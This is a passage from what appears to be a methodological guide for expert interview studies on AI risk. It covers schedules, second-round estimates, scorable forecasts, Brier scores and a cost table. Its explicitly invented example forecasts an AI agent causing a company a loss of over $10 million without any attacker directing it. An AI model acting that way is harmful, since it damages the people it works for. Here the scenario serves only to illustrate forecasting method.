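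In week 3, the team holds the other 12 interviews and traces the five or six most important claims to their sources. Two researchers separately sort the notes into themes, then compare results. On Friday, the team sends all 24 experts an anonymous summary of the estimates, the reasons on each side and any base rates it has found.

In week 4, the experts have three days to submit a second estimate in private. The researchers report the median and the spread. They invite the strongest dissenter to check their description of the dissent, and ask someone who took no part in the study to look for claims that go beyond the evidence. The published study includes the number of refusals and a date for scoring the forecasts.

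A typical interview study might report this finding:

> Experts are increasingly concerned that AI agents could cause serious security incidents.

Nobody could ever show that this was wrong. With invented results, a scorable version might read:

> We estimate a 35 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2027, a company listed on a US stock exchange will state in a regulatory filing that an AI agent caused it a loss of more than $10 million without an attacker directing the agent. This is the median of 24 second estimates, and the middle half ran from 15 to 60 per cent. The five interviewees who had investigated such an incident gave a median of 50 per cent. Three gave less than 10 per cent because they expect companies to blame ordinary software faults.

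If the event happens, the forecast's Brier score will be 0.42, and if it doesn't, 0.12. A drawback of the rewriting is that an incident a company conceals would count as no incident. The researchers should therefore also describe the broader danger in words and explain that the forecast covers only part of it.

The table gives rough costs for the steps that a quick interview study might otherwise skip.

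| Step | Researchers' time | Experts' time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit under the five rules | 20 hours | None | Arithmetic and judgement |
| Train researchers on anchoring | 1.5 hours | None | Experiments without an untrained group |
| Write and test three scorable questions | 12 hours | 2 hours | Past failures and judgement |
| Show a note on overconfidence | 1 hour | 1 hour | Randomised experiment with officials |
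| Ask for comparable events and private estimates first | 4 hours | 4 hours | Partly experiments, partly judgement |
| Use two question orders | 1 hour | None | Judgement |
| Record interests and direct knowledge | 2 hours | 2 hours | Past failures and judgement |
| Trace the main claims | 15 hours | Little | Past failures and judgement |
| Sort the notes separately | 20 hours | None | Judgement |
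| Collect second estimates | 8 hours | 8 hours | Tournament data, partly experimental |
| Publish dissent, refusals and a scoring date | 4 hours | Little | Past failures and judgement |

These steps take the researchers about 90 hours, roughly a fifth of three people's working time over four weeks. The experts spend about 35 hours in total, including the interviews. At $300 an hour, their time would cost about $10,500. No experiment has tested the whole combination. The note on overconfidence needs care, because it could lead an expert to raise a well-founded estimate of 1 per cent.

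If the sponsor allows only two weeks, the team should drop the second estimates and halve the number of interviews before it gives up private first estimates or tracing claims to their sources. If one expert in ten knows about a danger, cutting the number of randomly chosen interviewees from 24 to 12 lowers the chance that at least one of them knows about it from 92 to 72 per cent. The team would miss more dangers, but readers could still check where its main claims came from.
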